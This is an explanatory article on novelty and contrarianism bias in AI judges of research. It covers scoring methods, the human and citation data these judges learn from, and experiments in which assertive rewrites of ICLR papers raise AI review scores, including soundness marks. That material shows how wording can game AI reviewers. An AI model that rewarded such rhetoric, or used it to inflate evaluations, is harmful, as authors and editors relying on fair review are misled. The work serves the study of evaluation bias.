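# Novelty and contrarianism bias in AI judges of research and ideas

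## What AI judges of research do, and what would count as a bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) used to score, rank or choose between pieces of work. In research, this work can be a one-paragraph idea, an abstract, a project proposal or a full paper. Conferences, individual reviewers and builders of automated research systems use LLM judges, largely because there are more submissions than human experts can review. These judges may favour surprising, counterintuitive or grand claims over correct but ordinary ones. *Novelty bias* means giving work a higher score when it is, or seems, newer than other work that is equally correct and valuable. *Contrarianism bias* means giving a conclusion a higher score because it contradicts what people generally believe.

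### From paper to score

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the procedure as joining the text under evaluation to a context (mostly the prompt with the instructions) and letting the model continue, with the continuation serving as the evaluation. The "7" in "Overall rating: 7" therefore comes from the same word-by-word process as the sentences around it. The model also receives a paper's evidence and its salesmanship as one stream of text, which is the basic reason to suspect that the salesmanship could affect the score.

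The instructions usually contain a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. A typical example is the 2026 review form from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), on which human reviewers rated soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gave an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. Soundness is whether the methods and evidence can support the conclusion. Significance covers the importance of the problem and the work's likely influence, and originality includes new insights as well as new methods. ICML told reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, since an incremental paper can be perfectly sound and an exciting one has to meet the same technical standard.

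Researchers base their prompts for models on forms like this one. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models write reviews that covered strengths, weaknesses and suggestions. The models also rated soundness, significance, evidence and clarity from 1 to 4, gave an overall rating from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence. An *AI reviewer* is an LLM judge that writes a peer review with ratings.

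Often the model generates the overall rating as another judgement instead of averaging the sub-scores. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) tries a more mechanical method. The model goes through a checklist, adding a point for each sign of a good paper and subtracting one for each sign of a bad paper, and the total becomes a score from 1 to 10. Anyone looking for a bias can then trace the total back to particular items.

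Instead of scoring one paper at a time, a judge can compare two and name the better one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, did this with GPT-4o mini on random pairs of papers from ICLR 2024 (ICLR is another large machine-learning conference). They turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper $i$ a hidden strength $\beta_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

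$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

The strengths that best fit all the verdicts give the ranking. When the same model scored papers singly, most ratings bunched around 6 and 7 out of 10, so they hardly separated strong papers from weak ones. The top of the pairwise ranking averaged 20.00 citations per paper, against 11.41 for the papers picked by single ratings and 19.36 for those the human reviewers accepted. (Citations measure attention, and a wrong paper can get plenty.)

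In pairwise judging, the order of the two items can affect the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this on a general test set rather than on research papers. The weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the items were swapped, and one of the stronger judges changed 14.7%. Careful experimenters therefore run each pair in both orders.

### Where the judges are at work

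The largest deployment so far is at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, at less than a dollar per paper. It assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, with a code interpreter for checking calculations and a web search for related literature. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

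These reviews contained no scores or recommendation, so any bias could act only through their text, for instance through which weaknesses they raised. In the survey afterwards, 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. This may point to a bias but doesn't show its direction, since people could make the same complaint about a judge that misses real novelty or one that finds novelty everywhere. AAAI is repeating the arrangement for its 2027 conference, again with a single AI review that it calls "non-decisional".

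Unofficial use is harder to count. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. Conferences do not always welcome this use. At ICML 2026, area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee reviewers) graded the reviews they received. The grading form in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) assigns the lowest grade to reviews that look fully machine-written.

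A *reward model* makes the same kind of judgement for a different purpose. It is trained on preferences to give scores, which developers use to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers collect pairs of outputs in which someone chose one and rejected the other, then fit the reward model, again with Bradley–Terry, so that the chosen outputs tend to score higher.

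*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies the idea to research. One model, Scientific Thinker, proposes a group of ideas, and another, Scientific Judge, compares every idea with every other. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so in a group of eight, an idea that beats six of the other seven earns 6/7. Training pushes Scientific Thinker towards ideas that win, and if a quirk of the judge's taste decides some comparisons, training rewards that quirk too.

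### Four behaviours that look alike

Suppose an AI reviewer gives a high mark to a paper with a startling thesis. Several quite different things could have happened.

The judge may have reacted to *claimed novelty*, meaning a text's claims to be new, whether or not they are true. If so, adding "for the first time" to the abstract would raise the score even though the study had not changed.

An AI judge may also overrate how new an idea is. *Judged novelty* is the grade that a human or a model gives for newness. It can be too high even without any boasting in the text, for example because the judge doesn't know of a five-year-old paper with the same idea. Catching this error requires checking the earlier literature or asking experts who know it.

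The judge may also prefer surprising conclusions. A *surprising claim* is one that informed people thought improbable before they saw the evidence for it. Surprise differs from newness. The first measurement of a new compound's boiling point is new but unsurprising, and a fringe theory that experts consider improbable may be a century old.

Finally, the judge may approve nearly everything. Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them and the other two about two-thirds, where the conference itself had accepted under a quarter. A judge like that waves grand claims through, and dull ones as well. Someone who tested it only on grand claims would report a taste for grandness that it may not have. (Nor are these acceptance rates a *false-positive rate*, the share of unsound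 work that a judge approves as sound, since conferences turn down plenty of sound papers.)

In educational testing, *severity* is how harsh or lenient a rater is overall, and *halo* is the spread of a general impression from one criterion to the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures both in models that grade essays. Halo also matters when judging research, because an exciting idea could raise the mark for soundness.

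### What the word "bias" should mean

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a usable definition for surface features. Let $T$ be a change to a text that preserves its facts and logic, such as a new tone or a flattering label. An unbiased judge satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)],$$

meaning that the expected score $s$ is the same before and after the change. This covers claimed novelty well. It cannot cover real newness or surprise, because these belong to the content, and no rewording turns an expected result into an unexpected one.

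The wider definition has to hold more things fixed. A judge is biased if its expected score for work of equal correctness and value still varies with how new, surprising or grand the work is. Value is hard to hold fixed because it has to include whatever the rubric gives credit for, and research rubrics do give credit for originality. Conferences exist partly to tell people things they did not know. NeurIPS, a very large machine-learning conference, goes further in its 2026 guidelines, under which a paper whose main contribution is a negative result "must be surprising or unexpected in some way". A judge that marks down a predictable negative result under those guidelines is following its instructions.

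So a high originality score for original work is not evidence of bias. It would be evidence of bias if newness changed a sub-score it shouldn't affect, especially soundness, or changed the overall score by more than the rubric's credit for originality can explain. The second is hard to establish when, as at ICML, the review form describes the overall grades in words and assigns no weights to the criteria.

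### Why a gap from human scores settles little

The average gap between AI and human scores does not show whether a model favors new or surprising work. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) use "bias" to mean the directional gap between the two, though they are careful about what they conclude from it. They had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024, and its ratings averaged 1.460 points above the human ones on a ten-point scale. When they instructed it to be as selective as an area chair, including to pick the lower rating when undecided, the gap fell to 0.199. The model's ordering of the papers stayed about as close to the human ordering as before, with a rank correlation of 0.387 compared with 0.377, so most of the gap was general leniency.

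Human scores are also an unreliable benchmark. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that they disagreed on 23.0% of them. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.264 between one human's scores and another's, and 0.281 between the best model's scores and the humans'.

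When a model and a human disagree, the human may be wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with those of well-paid experts on 124 paper drafts, and found incorrect claims in the AI reviews at about a third of the human rate. They compared written reviews, not scores, so this does not show that AI ratings are right, but it does remove the presumption that the model is wrong when it disagrees with a human.

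A model that agrees with human reviewers can still be biased. Human reviewers have their own attitude to novelty, and a model that copied it would show no gap between its scores and theirs. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) points out that models can also match human reviewers on average while differing in harshness, in how they use the scale and in which criteria affect their scores.

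### A small worked example

The alternative is to change one thing at a time. Here are three invented abstracts.

- **A (plain):** "We compared self-testing with rereading in 400 chemistry students. After a week the self-testing group scored 6 points higher, in line with earlier studies, which covered other subjects."
- **B (bold):** "For the first time in chemistry, we establish the decisive power of self-testing. Across 400 students it beat rereading by 6 points after a week, confirming on new ground what studies in other subjects had found."
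- **C (plain):** "We compared self-testing with rereading in 400 chemistry students. After a week the rereading group scored 6 points higher, contrary to earlier studies, which covered other subjects."

A and B describe the same study. C describes another study, of the same design and quality, that came out the other way. Suppose an AI reviewer using ICML's scales returns these scores, also invented:

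| Abstract | Soundness (1–4) | Originality (1–4) | Overall (1–6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: plain, expected result | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B: bold, same study as A | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C: plain, unexpected result | 4 | 3 | 5 |

B differs from A only in wording, so its extra point for originality is a reaction to claimed novelty, and that point also raised its overall score. C's extra point for originality is defensible, since C gives readers an insight they did not have. But C's 4 for soundness is suspicious, because its design and sample are the same as A's. The judge seems to have rewarded the conclusion for its direction, which would be contrarianism bias.

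Comparing A with C doesn't cleanly test for bias, because their conclusions conflict and anyone who trusts the earlier studies will think A is more likely to be right. Equal quality therefore doesn't make them equally likely to be true. If C had received a 2 for soundness, it would be hard to tell whether the judge was biased or reasonably cautious. A cleaner test would use surprising claims that the tester already knows to be true or false.

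Neither comparison can show that a judge is too lenient, because a point added to every score cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. To test for leniency, the tester would submit a version with a fatal flaw, such as having no comparison group, and see whether the judge approves it. To check whether the judge overrates novelty, the tester would submit an abstract whose idea has a known predecessor.

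A single triplet of original, assertive rewrite and cautious rewrite proves nothing, because a model's scores vary from run to run. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made an assertive and a cautious rewrite of each of 120 real ICLR submissions. They compared versions of the same paper because stronger work often comes with more confident prose, so comparing different papers can't show which of the two raised the score. If both rewrites score above the original, the rewriting itself probably helped, and only the difference between their scores is evidence about the effect of boldness.

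## What the judges learn from: human reviews, citations and preference ratings

If an AI judge favours bold claims, it probably learned to do so in training. During pretraining, every general language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text that includes published research. Developers then adjust most models with ratings in which people chose between answers. Builders of specialised judges may add peer reviews or citation counts. Nearly all of this material comes from people, who have a mixed record of judging novelty.

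### Pretraining on published papers

In 1971 the sociologist Murray Davis argued in his essay "That's Interesting!" that theories spread because they deny something their audience assumes, largely regardless of whether they are true. People find a theory obvious if it confirms what they assume and absurd if it denies everything they assume, so successful theories fall in between. Davis was interpreting well-known social theories and didn't measure anything, but if he is even partly right, the published literature over-represents claims that upset expectations.

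Figures on replications (studies that repeat earlier ones) also suggest a preference for new findings. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of 100 high-impact journals in which replications made up 1% of published studies, and a survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred to publish new findings. The count depends on how replication is defined. Another study it cites counted 33 of 42 papers in a leading social psychology journal as replications, but it included "conceptual" ones, which test an old idea in a new way.

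A model trained on this literature has seen far more papers that announce discoveries than papers that confirm old results. If it judges a paper partly by how much it resembles published work, it could score papers that announce discoveries higher. But the same literature repeats accepted views many times, so a claim that contradicts them should look improbable to the model. Pretraining could therefore produce a judge that rewards the language of discovery but marks down findings that are actually surprising. These effects are inferred from the training text, and only tests of a judge's behaviour can show which is stronger.

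### Peer reviews and the human baseline

Developers tune a model on peer reviews by showing it papers with their human-written reviews and adjusting it to make it more likely to produce those reviews. The model learns the reviewers' attitude to novelty along with their vocabulary. That attitude seems to depend on whether the reviewers are reading a proposal or a finished paper.

The best-known evidence on proposals comes from Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They helped run a grant competition at a US medical school, with 150 proposals and 142 evaluators. Each evaluator received 15 randomly assigned proposals and did not know who had written them. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that no paper in PubMed, a database of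 biomedical research, had combined before. On a ten-point scale, the most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points below the least novel one. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty went with a higher score.

That estimate depends on statistical adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals to evaluators at random, but they could not randomize novelty, so they had to adjust for topic, the applicant's publication record and features of the proposal such as its number of figures. They had the data to do this for only 689 of their 2,130 evaluator–proposal pairs. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrank to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no penalty. They also could not rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects, so the evaluators may have been right to score them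 lower.

The pattern reverses for finished papers. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. A manuscript scored high for novelty if its reference list included pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

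Familiarity helped even more. Teplitskiy and colleagues also scored how conventional a manuscript's typical journal pairing was, and the journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. The two scores can both be high, since a paper may add a few odd combinations to a well-known base, and such papers generally did best. (The sample has a hole in it: about half of the manuscripts that the journal *Cell* rejected are missing, because nobody could trace them to a later publication.)

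Much of the preference for novelty came from editors. Across the journals with review data, reviewers' recommendations had no strong relation to novelty. At *Cell*, among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth at a rate 18.1 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. A model tuned on review texts learns mostly from reviewers, while one tuned on acceptance decisions also learns from editors, so two judges built from the same conference or journal could weigh novelty differently.

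Neither study measured contrarianism bias. A paper can combine rare keywords or distant journals and still reach the expected conclusion, and one that overturns a textbook result may cite only the usual journals. The studies also don't strictly establish novelty bias, because they couldn't control for the work's true value.

### Why proposals and papers might differ

Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss several explanations, and the one they find most compelling doesn't involve bias. It assumes that reviewers value research for how much it changes their beliefs. A claim can only change reviewers' beliefs if they doubt it at first. A finished paper has results that can persuade them, but a proposal doesn't.

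Some invented numbers show how this works. Reviewers give a surprising claim a 10% chance of being true and an expected claim 80%. At the proposal stage the surprising project looks like a poor bet. Then both studies report positive results, and in each case the evidence is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 20 \approx 2.2 \;\Rightarrow\; 69\%, \qquad \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times 20 = 80 \;\Rightarrow\; 99\%.$$

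The surprising paper changed the reviewers' beliefs by 59 points and the expected one by 19, so reviewers who reward changes of belief will prefer the surprising paper. But it also has a 31% chance of being wrong, compared with about 1% for the expected one. Reviewers who prefer it are trading some reliability for information. That isn't a mistake, but a journal full of such papers will contain more errors than a journal of expected results.

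A model trained on these decisions gets examples of surprising papers succeeding, but no record of the tradeoff reviewers made. Conference reviews also mostly concern finished work, where results can support an unusual claim. A model tuned on those reviews and then used to rank untested ideas may give the ideas credit that human reviewers reserve for results.

### NovBench: general models and review-tuned models

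In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models write about novelty with and without tuning on peer reviews. They took 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a large conference on language processing, and used a model to extract the sentences in each introduction that describe what is new. They gave these sentences to 11 general models and eight models tuned on peer reviews. Each model wrote an assessment of the paper's novelty, sorted into positive, neutral and negative comments, and the researchers compared the mix with that of the human reviewers' comments.

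Their measure of agreement is

$$1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-t_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the model's comments in category $i$ and $t_i$ is the human share. A score of 1 means an identical mix. The formula ignores direction. If humans write 60% positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative comments (invented figures), then a soft model at 60/35/5 and a harsh one at 45/20/35 both score 0.85.

The two models that Wu and colleagues examined closely were about equally far from the humans. The general model GPT-4o scored 0.698 and the review-tuned model SEA-S scored 0.716. Compared with the humans, GPT-4o wrote fewer negative comments, more neutral ones and a similar share of positive ones, while SEA-S wrote many more negative comments and fewer positive ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that general models tend to accommodate users, and that models tuned on reviews learn to be critical, sometimes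 to the point of inventing faults.

This suggests that the training data determines the direction of a judge's bias, and it fits the near-universal acceptance that Verma and colleagues found with several OpenAI models. I would not rely on it much yet.

The two models differ in developer, size and underlying model as well as in tuning, so a better-controlled test would compare one model before and after it was trained on reviews. GPT-5, a later general model, matched the human mix less closely than GPT-4o did, with a score of 0.483. Including examples of human evaluations in the prompt raised this to 0.541, so a few examples can bring a model's mix slightly closer to the human one without any training.

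NovBench also gave the models only the authors' own account of what was new, without the rest of the paper, so it measures how models respond to claimed novelty. It cannot show whether SEA-S was too harsh or GPT-4o too kind about any particular idea, because its standard of comparison was the reviewers' tone.

### What citations reward

A citation count records how often later papers mention a work. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists cite work mainly because it helps them persuade their readers, and less because it is valid.

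*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations with the outcomes of three projects that repeated experiments published in psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. Across 80 papers, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that replicated. Before the replications, experts had bet on which results would hold up, and the papers they doubted also had more citations. The experts may have doubted these papers because the claims were surprising, but they could also have been judging the original evidence, which was already published.

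Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors may apply lower standards to interesting results, but they say plainly that their data do not establish a cause. Their sample is also small, and other work complicates the picture:

- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the published failure went with a 14% fall in citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found no significant change after the failure, and only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged it.
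- *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations do not predict replicability in psychology in either direction.
- *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found an advantage of 3.4 citations on average for reproducible models in its data from 2013 to 2020. Reproducing a computational model is a different test from repeating an experiment on new people.

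Citations are a poor guide to whether a paper's findings are true. False work seems to be cited more than true work in some fields and samples, and less in others.

Citations do not clearly favour new work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers vary more in their citation counts, often gain recognition late, and are less likely to be among the most cited over a short period. A judge trained on the early citations of recent papers might learn to undervalue novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues, however, found slightly more citations for novel submissions after one year. In a smaller sample they found fewer after five years, but that result depended on which other factors they controlled for.

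### Scientific Judge, step by step

Scientific Judge, from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, learns directly from citation counts. Its developers started with 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv, published through 2024, and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts $c_{\text{hi}}$ and $c_{\text{lo}}$ were far enough apart:

$$c_{\text{hi}}-c_{\text{lo}}\ge 8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c_{\text{hi}}-c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}}}\ge 0.3.$$

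A pair of papers with 12 and 4 citations qualifies, but a pair with 40 and 32 does not, because the gap is only 20% of the larger count. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics. The matching removes some shortcuts the judge could use, such as picking the older paper or the one from the busier field.

In training, the model reads both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It does this eight times for each pair. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that scored above the average for the eight more likely. The model isn't told what makes a paper good, and it can use any pattern in the text that helps it predict the winner.

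The larger of the two main versions improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on test pairs, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. An answer counted only if the model gave it with the pair shown in both orders. Training on citations also improved its accuracy on other measures. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% on pairs of conference submissions with very different review scores, and from 78.1% to 86.3% on pairs that differed in online attention, such as news and social media mentions.

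*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* includes examples of the judge's reasoning, which give some idea of what it learned. The judge correctly picked a report on a large language model over a paper with machine-checked proofs, which it called rigorous but niche. It favoured Google's report on Gemini 2.5 partly for its "brand power". It also picked a widely used software library over a new method in the same area. It seems to give more weight to popular topics, broad uses and famous names than to novelty. However, these are a few selected cases, and a model's written reasoning does not always show what decided its answer.

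### From citation judge to idea generator

The developers then used a small version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, through the tournaments between ideas described in the previous section. Scientific Thinker read 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025 and proposed follow-ups to them. To measure progress, the developers asked three other language models which of two ideas would get more citations, and took the majority vote. The larger version of Scientific Thinker beat its untrained counterpart 81.5% of the time. It still won 73.0% of the time when a model without citation training supplied the rewards during training, so much of the gain did not depend on learning from citations.

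This set-up could reward interesting papers over true ones for two reasons. First, the judge is rewarded for choosing the paper with more citations, even if that paper is false and the other is true. Second, the judge sees only titles and abstracts, which show a lot about a paper's topic and ambition but little about its soundness. The judge will therefore rely on topic and ambition, even in fields where sound work earns more citations.

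The problem gets worse when the judge compares generated ideas. Scientific Thinker is instructed to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper. The published examples describe successful experiments that nobody had run, including one in which the method improves on existing ones across mathematics, coding and science tasks. When both abstracts report imaginary results, the judge has no evidence to weigh, and the generator can claim better results without having to produce them. The later section on AI-scientist systems covers what happens when such selection repeats over many rounds.

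The developers did not test whether the judge prefers interesting claims to true ones. They did check other explanations for its accuracy, and found that the improvement persisted on 541 pairs linked to the same computer scientist and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. They acknowledge that citations are imperfect feedback and that no one has tried out the generated ideas. A fairly easy way to test for a preference for interesting claims would be to show the judge pairs of experiments from the replication projects, one that held up and one that failed, and see which it picks. The experiments would have to be little-known, since the famous failures may be in the model's training data.

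### Preference ratings and confident language

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined people's preference ratings of chatbot answers and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

Reward models appear to inherit this. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached statements of high or low confidence to answers and found that reward models favoured high confidence regardless of the answer's quality. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, found a similar effect in LLM judges, including GPT-4o. Phrases expressing either confidence or doubt tended to lower the verdict, and phrases of doubt lowered it more. The judges in these experiments are now several generations old, so the effect may well differ in size in current models.

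All three studies concern chatbot answers, where a hedge means something different than it does in a research paper. In a chatbot answer, "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure" is a sign that the writer may not know, so a judge has some reason to prefer a firm answer. In a paper, "these results suggest" often means that the authors have matched their claim to their evidence. A judge that applied its preference for firm answers to research would mark down careful authors. The next section covers experiments that test this directly by rewriting the same paper in assertive and cautious versions.

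A preference for confident language would not make a judge contrarian, because an author can be confident or cautious about any result, ordinary or startling. Preference ratings may even work against startling claims, because raters also reward answers they believe are correct, which on settled questions are usually the conventional ones.

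## How the wording of novelty claims moves AI review scores

AI reviewers react to claimed novelty. Li and colleagues published an experiment in August 2026 that tested assertive and cautious rewrites. Cautious wording lowered scores more than assertive wording raised them.

### One paper, 25 versions

The 120 submissions, all to ICLR 2026, came from six bands of human rating, from poor to very good, with 20 in each band. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each rewrote every paper 12 times, for a total of 24 rewrites per paper. Each rewrite started from the original and pushed one of six features of the writing in one of two directions, for example towards more assertive or more cautious claims of novelty.

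Five AI reviewers then rated the originals and the rewrites on a ten-point scale, without being told which was which. They used both a standard prompt, which follows an ordinary conference rubric, and a stricter one. The stricter prompt lowered the scores but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

The versions come from the same paper, so differences in research quality can't explain a gap between their scores. If the rewriters didn't change the content, the wording caused the gap.

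Let $r$ be the effect of being rewritten at all, $b$ the gain from boldness and $c$ the cost of caution. The two rewrites then differ from the original by

$$s_{\text{bold}}-s_{\text{orig}} = r+b, \qquad s_{\text{cautious}}-s_{\text{orig}} = r-c.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $r$ and leaves $b+c$, the full effect of switching from a cautious tone to a bold one.

### Which features mattered

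The table gives the average change from the original score, across both rewriting models and all five reviewers.

| Feature | The two directions | Both prompts | Standard prompt alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty stance | more assertive / more cautious | +0.19 / −0.35 | +0.13 / −0.34 |
| Evidence framing | more / less emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 / −0.30 | +0.20 / −0.26 |
| Scope | broader / narrower reach | +0.14 / −0.29 | +0.15 / −0.27 |
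| Contributions | signposted / woven into the text | +0.19 / +0.05 | +0.16 / +0.05 |
| Technical register | more formal / plainer | +0.14 / +0.03 | +0.13 / +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | more complex / simpler | +0.02 / +0.01 | +0.04 / 0.00 |

A paper scored 0.54 points higher when it described its novelty assertively than when it did so cautiously. The gap was 0.59 points for evidence framing and a little over 0.4 for scope. Fancier vocabulary had almost no effect, so the reviewers were responding to how strongly a paper stated its novelty, results and scope, and not simply to impressive prose.

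A half-point difference on a ten-point scale can matter because many papers sit near the borderline. Li and colleagues also counted how often a version received at least a 6, the rating that marks a paper as acceptable. Assertive versions did so 12 percentage points more often than cautious ones. The difference was 13 percentage points for evidence framing and 9 for scope.

For each of these three features, the bolder version scored higher, as expected, in more than 100 of the 120 papers. The effect also appeared in papers that human reviewers had rated highly, and its size did not rise or fall steadily with their ratings.

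The sub-scores are more worrying than the overall scores. Novelty stance and evidence framing moved the marks for contribution and soundness more than the mark for presentation, which a change of tone could fairly affect. A paper's soundness mark should not depend on whether it claims to be new.

### Caution costs more than boldness gains

Cautious rewrites of novelty stance lowered scores nearly twice as much as assertive ones raised them, and the same was true for scope. Evidence framing moved scores by about the same amount in both directions.

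For novelty, this asymmetry would disappear only if rewriting by itself lowered scores by about 0.08, since $b$ and $c$ are equal only when $r$ is about −0.08. The rewrites that changed only vocabulary and syntax give a rough estimate of $r$, and they moved scores by +0.02 and +0.01. On that estimate, boldness raises the novelty score by about 0.18 and caution lowers it by about 0.36.

Cautious rewrites lowered scores more than assertive rewrites raised them, possibly because AI reviewers treat modest wording as an admission of weakness. That would fit the preference for confident language that models seem to pick up from human ratings. Alternatively, conference submissions may already be so assertive that a rewriter can remove more assertive language than it can add. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it fixed the direction of each rewrite but not its extent. On either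 explanation, authors who hedge more than their colleagues lose points, and authors who already write like everyone else gain little by making stronger claims.

### How much depends on the reviewer

The averages hide large differences between reviewers. These are the changes for novelty stance under the standard prompt:

| AI reviewer | GPT-5.5 rewrites: assertive / cautious | Opus 4.8 rewrites: assertive / cautious |
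| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.12 / −0.25 | +0.10 / −0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.23 / −0.33 | +0.27 / −0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.29 / −0.38 | +0.38 / −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.06 / 0.00 | +0.10 / −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.15 / −0.47 | −0.06 / −0.50 |

The assertive versions scored higher than the cautious ones in all ten combinations, by 0.06 to 0.76 points. The gap averaged 0.55 points when Opus 4.8 wrote the two versions and 0.39 when GPT-5.5 did. No single number describes the effect of claiming novelty, and an editor can learn little about one reviewer from the gap measured for another.

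Claude Sonnet 5 instead rated the assertive versions below the originals. It also rated rewrites that changed only vocabulary and syntax an average of 0.13 points below the originals, so most of the loss seems to come from the rewriting itself rather than from a penalty for hype. Sonnet 5 scored the assertive versions about the same as those rewrites, and the cautious versions about a third of a point lower.

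Scores also drifted towards the middle of the scale. Under the standard prompt, rewrites that played up the evidence gained 1.05 points on average when the AI reviewer had given the original between 1 and 3, and lost 0.19 when it had given the original 8 or more. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, because most versions received a single review from each model and a model's ratings vary from run to run. A paper that usually gets a 6 but happens to get an 8 will probably get a lower rating next time, however it is rewritten. The limits of the scale add to the drift, since a 10 cannot rise. The drift does not appear when the papers are sorted by human rating, which is what one would expect if it came from chance in the AI reviewer's first score.

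Tone still affects scores despite the drift. Where GPT-5 mini had given the original at least an 8, scores fell for both kinds of GPT-5.5 novelty rewrite, but by less for the assertive ones (0.77 points) than for the cautious ones (1.81). Because of the drift, though, an author whose paper scores poorly with an AI reviewer and then scores better after polishing has learned very little about whether the polishing helped.

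### Did the content stay the same?

We can conclude that wording changed the scores only if the rewriters left the content alone, and Li and colleagues gave them a lot of freedom. The rewriters could change captions, tables and the way a paper presents its results. Li and colleagues told them to preserve the methods, reported values and findings, but the automatic checks covered only structural items such as citations, figure files, equations and code. These checks can't detect the removal of a sentence comparing the method with its strongest rival.

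Rewrites of evidence framing are the most likely to change a paper's content along with its wording. The negative direction calls for less emphasis on comparative advantage, and a rewriter could comply by dropping a comparison that the reviewer needs. A lower score would then be reasonable. Something similar can happen with novelty. A rewriter who softens "No earlier method handles missing data" to "our method handles missing data" removes information about the field as well as a boast. The AI reviewers had no web search, so they could check such statements only against the paper and what they had learned in training.

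Lost content probably doesn't explain most of the effect. The vocabulary rewrites allowed the same freedom to change the text but barely moved the scores, so careless rewriting in general isn't the cause. A few faulty rewrites also could not have made the bolder version score higher for more than 100 of 120 papers.

Another experiment gives some idea of how often a model damages the content when it changes the tone. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 restyle research ideas and asked human annotators to check samples. The annotators found that the substance of the original survived in 92.5% of the overconfident versions and 87.5% of the versions that combined a grand vision, claims of novelty and talk of applications. If one in eight of the cautious novelty rewrites had also lost substance, their scores would have to drop by about 2.8 points on average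 to produce the whole average loss of 0.35. This is only a rough check, since the rewriting models and the texts were different.

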